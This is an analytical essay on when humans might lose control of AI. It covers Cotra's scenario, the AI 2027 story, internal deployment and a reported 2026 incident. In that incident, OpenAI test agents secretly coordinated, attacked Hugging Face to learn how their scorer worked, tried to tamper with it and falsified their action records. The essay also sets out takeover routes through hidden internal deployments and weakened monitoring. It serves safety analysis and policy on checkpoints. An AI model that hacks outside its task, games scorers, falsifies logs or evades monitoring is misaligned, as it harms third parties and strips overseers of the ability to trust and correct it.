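The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades. If so, people could notice growing dependence and change course. Their argument separates what a model can do from what people do with it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* outlines the stages: inventors find a new method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations then change their procedures, structures and rules. Each stage depends on progress in the one before, and the later stages move only as fast as institutions can change.

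In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. A language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early users make simple apps with it. Software that adapts closely to each person would come later. He also points to a large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

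Radiology supports their view. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the work better, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have created the shortage that Kulveit and colleagues fear from anticipatory disinvestment. Because they kept hiring radiologists, they can still do without the models.

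Rapid progress in AI since then doesn't refute the argument. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to accept their thesis, because the thesis is about how technology spreads through society. By the same reasoning, an impressive model isn't a good reason to reject it. Evidence that organisations were changing how they work much faster than they did with earlier technologies would count against it.

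*AI is not normal technology* objects that effects that arrive gradually at first can speed up later, and that a slow start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption can also produce deep dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, which gave people time to object, yet modern cities can't function without it. People rarely regret that dependence, because electricity has no aims of its own. Time to correct course helps only if people see a reason to use it, and Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects life to look good for much of the transition.

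Even Narayanan's view of the future involves heavy reliance on AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which he foresees chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. They could in theory take those decisions back, but in practice that would depend on whether anyone at the company could still make them, and whether competitors that still deferred to AI would drive it out of business.

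The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI industry. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and protect patients before changing how it works, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. An AI company could therefore come to depend on its models while most other organizations are still deciding how to use them.

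## Whether control is lost before deployment

In Cotra's 2022 scenario, people lose control after Magma puts Alex to work on the outside world. Other researchers expect them to lose it earlier, while the company is still training the model or using it only for its own research. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as deployment. Cotra includes some work, such as improving AI software, that a company could do entirely in-house, running a million copies of the model without selling it to anyone. Most people would now call that internal deployment, which means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

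The rest of the disagreement matters because it determines when a check would help. If people lose control only after release, testing the model the week before is early enough. If they lose it during months of internal research, the same test comes too late, and the model may have helped write the test.

### Cause, trigger and point of no return

People who disagree about when control is lost are often referring to different events. In Cotra's scenario, the cause is training that rewards Alex for deceiving its evaluators. The trigger is the launch of many copies into a world that changes too fast for people to follow. The point of no return is when people can no longer prevent a takeover, which may come some time after the launch.

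In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people trying to reduce the risk should plan around the point of no return, because the takeover itself might come years later. He gave three examples of how that point could be reached. A company might have a superhuman agent safely confined, while nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build and release their own. Weaker systems might become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Or AI persuasion tools might make public debate so tribal that nobody can get others to listen to warnings about the risk.

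The confined agent example is the only one in which anyone has built a model that could take over, and that model has done nothing yet. People have lost the time to persuade the next company. The point of no return therefore comes before the trigger, whereas in Cotra's 2022 story it comes after.

Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their influence over it. On that day, a government could still have the power to stop AI development, even if nobody could persuade it to. He also allowed that they might lose this influence gradually over several years, and might already have started to. His argument is a good reason not to wait for a visible crisis, but it doesn't give lawmakers a specific date to write into law.

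Cotra similarly worried in 2022 that by the time people saw uncontroversial proof that models were willing and able to take power, a takeover attempt might be months away or might already have happened.

### Losing control during training

In Cotra's account, Alex is already disposed before deployment to seize control once an attempt would be worthwhile, and deployment only improves its chances of success. If no test can show whether Alex has this disposition, the decision to train it is the last one Magma makes in full control.

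But while a bad disposition can cause a loss of control, Magma can still delete the model or store it without deploying it. For people to lose control during training, the model would have to act then, such as by copying itself to outside computers or interfering with its own rewards. Cotra left escape out of her story to keep it simple. That omission is less realistic now, because developers train agents by letting them run programs on real computers, sometimes for hours, which gives a model more ways to escape than Alex had.

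In 2023, Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra started with the journalist Kelsey Piper, published advice that fits this early date. An open letter had just called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The post welcomed slower progress but argued that the most important time to pause would be later, when the next model would be powerful enough to replace people entirely. It said companies should then take as long as they needed to work on alignment with the models they already had.

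The post gave several reasons to doubt that a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve much. Few companies could have trained anything larger than GPT-4 in that time, so it would mostly have held back OpenAI. Its rivals might have used the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then have rushed into an even larger training run. The post argued that it would be better to have outsiders audit every new generation of models for dangerous capabilities, and to repeatedly pause, make models slightly bigger, and pause again.

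If a company pauses before training, no dangerous model exists yet, but nobody can test the model either. The company has to predict from earlier models whether the next one could replace people, and evaluators have trouble measuring what even a finished model can do. These predictions are more reliable when each model is only a little larger than the last. The company could also stop to test the model partway through training, though by then the model would already have some of the capabilities that worried the company.

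### Losing control inside the company

An AI company can use its best model months before anyone else does, and the most valuable use is often building the next one. That work can give the model access to the training code, the tests and the systems that monitor other models. Suppose Alex writes part of the training code for its successor, helps design the safety tests and summarises the results. If Alex had a hidden aim, it could try to pass that aim on, and people would examine the successor with tools Alex had helped make. After a few generations, the company might release a model that had been out of its control from the start.

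In an April 2025 report on internal deployment, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described how a company could lose control by applying a misaligned system to its own AI research. The report also described a separate danger, that a few people could use AI systems to gather power without outsiders noticing. A model loyal to its company would prevent the loss of control but could make it easier for those few people to gather power.

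Outsiders have few ways to see any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public use exposes a model to scrutiny that internal use does not, and that companies often respond once problems become visible. Most legal obligations begin only when a company releases the system. If only researchers use a model, far fewer people can notice a flaw in it than could notice GPT-4o's flattery, and the flaw may affect every later model.

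The best-known story about this order of events is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each new model mainly to speed up its own research. By the autumn of 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 do most of that research and secretly plan to make their successor loyal to themselves. The company's researchers find evidence of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds its successor, and AI systems win the government's trust and take over by 2030. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4, later shuts it down, and returns to models whose reasoning people can read.

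The two endings of AI 2027 diverge over whether OpenBrain keeps using a model it has never released to the public. If it makes the wrong choice, the takeover is still years away, but people have lost their best chance to prevent it. A story can't show how likely this is, but it can show that losing control before deployment is a coherent possibility, and that the decisive choice might fall to a handful of people at one company.

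METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that in early 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

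The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. Under these arrangements, real problems are more likely to have been left out than false ones included, which is a reason to treat the finding as conservative.

### The Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the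 designers had not intended.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, some of them found a way to exchange messages, and within hours more than 50 were doing so. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who took one minute to read each message or file would need 146 eight-hour days to review them all.

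About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the correct data for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the data and would fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to get the answers. OpenAI had never switched on a check on how the data was obtained, so the simple cheat of submitting it would have succeeded.

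The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and other agents divided these into smaller jobs. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the rest useful information. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

This behaviour bears on whether copies that each want a high score would help one another. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to sacrifice it. However, many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves or were nearly out of time. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", so the evidence still favours some real cooperation.

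### Falsified records

The agents feared the scorer, so they tried to falsify the records of their actions. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in doing so. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records contained false entries, which showed the agent doing one thing while it did another. The investigators found only small trials, but they could not rule out larger ones, since better falsifications would be harder to detect. They saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite its past record by 13 July.

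When the agents explained why they wanted to change the records, they always wrote about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so investigators could read their motives directly. That is encouraging for monitoring, but it depended on what the agents were worried about. Agents that expected people to read their reasoning might have disguised it more.

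Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents missed some of the falsified entries. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that they could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis, and were not confident that they would have noticed.

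### How much the incident settles

The incident is strong evidence against Cotra's picture of an orderly lab phase before deployment. OpenAI was testing these agents when they reached the internet, formed large teams and harmed another company. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack. Cotra expected coordination between agents to become dangerous after deployment, but it began before then.

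More than one model took part, so agents don't need identical weights to cooperate. But all the models came from OpenAI, and many of the agents faced the same problem, so the incident is much weaker evidence about whether models from rival companies would work together when their aims conflict.

The incident was also some way from a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and lasting power would have been of little use to them afterward. They looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one. OpenAI had given them a hacking task, so their hacking was less surprising than it would have been from an agent sorting invoices, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

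People regained control, but the way this happened doesn't show that their control was secure. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI has reported that agents broke into more of its own systems after that, in a period the investigation did not cover. The incident was a failure of oversight that revealed underlying faults and some early signs of danger, but nobody has shown that it came close to a point where people could no longer regain control.

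### Cotra's revised order of events

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in August 2026 that the incident felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, by a route that begins with taking over the AI company. She admitted that she had been wrong about several things beforehand. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal answers.

In her revised account, agents first set up a hidden deployment inside the company and weaken the systems that would detect it. People keep supplying computers and training better models, and the hidden group of agents recruits these models or shapes them to its own ends. The newer models hide the group better and extend its reach. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls both the company and the development of future models. By then, governments and armed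 forces may depend fully on those models, which would let the group seize power by force.

This moves the trigger from mass deployment to an event inside the company, but deployment still matters because it makes society dependent on the models. As long as society can manage without them, a government that discovered the problem could still cut off the company's electricity. Once society can't, the company's loss of control becomes a loss for everyone. Cotra had barely mentioned dependence in 2022, but it now helps determine when control can no longer be recovered.

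She claimed that within six months, by around the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment. Some readers mistook this for a prediction of a takeover in that time. The agents would also need a motive, which she thought one more jump of the same size in their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could supply.

"More than half of the way" is a judgement, because nobody knows how much further there is to go. Going from cheating on a test to building a hidden organisation that lasts for years may be one more step of the same kind, or it may require aims that no current training produces. Her account also needs many things to go wrong. If it had six independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all six happening would be only 26 per cent. But the steps aren't independent, since agents that had disabled the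 monitoring would find everything afterwards easier. The early steps, which all take place inside the company, therefore deserve most of the attention.

She also pointed out that the agents had made little effort to hide from people and could easily have done more. A later group of agents might leave less evidence, so this incident could be the clearest warning people get.

### Keeping a model in-house

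In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

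These are the views of unnamed staff, and the tests behind them are not public. They show that informed people are worried, but that is weaker evidence than a published result. Whatever the tests found, the debate about keeping models in-house is relevant here because the answer depends on when control is lost.

Keeping a model internal is the cautious choice if the danger begins with public release. But if the danger begins when a model helps to build its successor, the company would give up customers and outside scrutiny while keeping the most dangerous use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. To get the full benefit of caution, a company would also have to keep the model out of its own research, where the pressure to use it would be greatest.

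When Cotra's scenario first appeared, one reader found the mass deployment of Alex the least believable part, because large companies were so afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity. That reader may yet be right about public release. But those fears are a much weaker reason not to use a model in-house, where a mistake is less likely to reach a customer or a newspaper.

### No single moment

Cotra sharply separated training from deployment only to simplify her story. She expected a more gradual future, in which Magma would have been using somewhat weaker models to automate parts of its research before Alex arrived. She was not convinced that this made the situation much safer.

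Cursor already updates Composer every five hours, which blurs the line between training and deployment. In AI 2027, a model called Agent-2 never really finishes training, because the company updates its weights every day. If a model keeps learning from the work it does after release, nobody can say whether a new fault appeared before deployment or after it. Tests also go out of date. If an outside team spent 60 days examining one version of a model on Cursor's schedule, the model would have been updated 288 times before the team reported its findings.

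Companies could still set checkpoints for a model that changes gradually, just as the law sets a driving age even though children grow up gradually. They could repeat an examination at fixed intervals, as METR plans to do with its assessment of internal agents, or whenever a model reached a set level of ability. They could also tie checks to yes-or-no decisions about permissions, such as whether a model may change the monitoring system or whether a person must approve its training code. This would work even for a model that never stopped learning.

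### Where to put a checkpoint

An early check can prevent more of the risk than a late one, but there is less evidence to base it on. Suppose a model brings a 10 per cent risk that people permanently lose control. A check before training removes a fifth of the risk still ahead, because there is no model to examine yet. A check before internal use removes half of the risk still ahead, and one before release removes 70 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each check would remove, depending on when people would lose control. All the figures are invented.

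| Risk in training, internal use and after release | Check before training | Check before internal use | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 and 1 points | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1, 6 and 3 points | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1, 1 and 8 points | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

A check before release is the best single choice only if most of the danger comes after release. A check before internal use does fairly well in every row, so it is attractive to someone who doesn't know which row is right. Other detection rates would change the ranking, and a company can check more than once.

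Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in November 2026 that would do so. He opposes a general pause, but the measures he outlined in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* cover all of the rival dates:

| If people lose control | A checkpoint should come | Amodei's closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Before a large training run, and during it | Government power to block risky training |
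| Inside the company | Before a model helps to build its successor | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model does so |
| After release | Before outsiders can use the model | Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing |
| At no single moment | Repeatedly, for as long as the company operates | Evaluators who work inside the labs |

The wait is the most unusual of these, because it applies to a finished model that the company may never intend to sell. At the pace METR measured in November, 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of the time it takes for time horizons to double. A company that waits that long could fall behind rivals that don't have to, which is a reason to require the wait by law. Legislators may take far longer than 90 days to respond to a new model, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares their slowness to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's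 talking tree. If the waiting period were already law, it would start without a new decision from them.

Whether 90 days would be long enough depends on what the evaluators could see. The METR and Redwood investigators needed three visits over about two and a half weeks to understand less than one week of the agents' activity, and they managed it only after OpenAI gave them far more data than it had at first. They also knew that something had gone wrong, whereas evaluators searching a new model for a hidden aim would have no incident to start from, and the model might recognise their tests.

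The rule would also need a definition of "much stronger". If it meant twice as capable on some agreed measure, a company could improve its model by 20 per cent five times, making it about 2.5 times as capable, without ever triggering the rule. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one evaluators examined, rather than the last one the company built.
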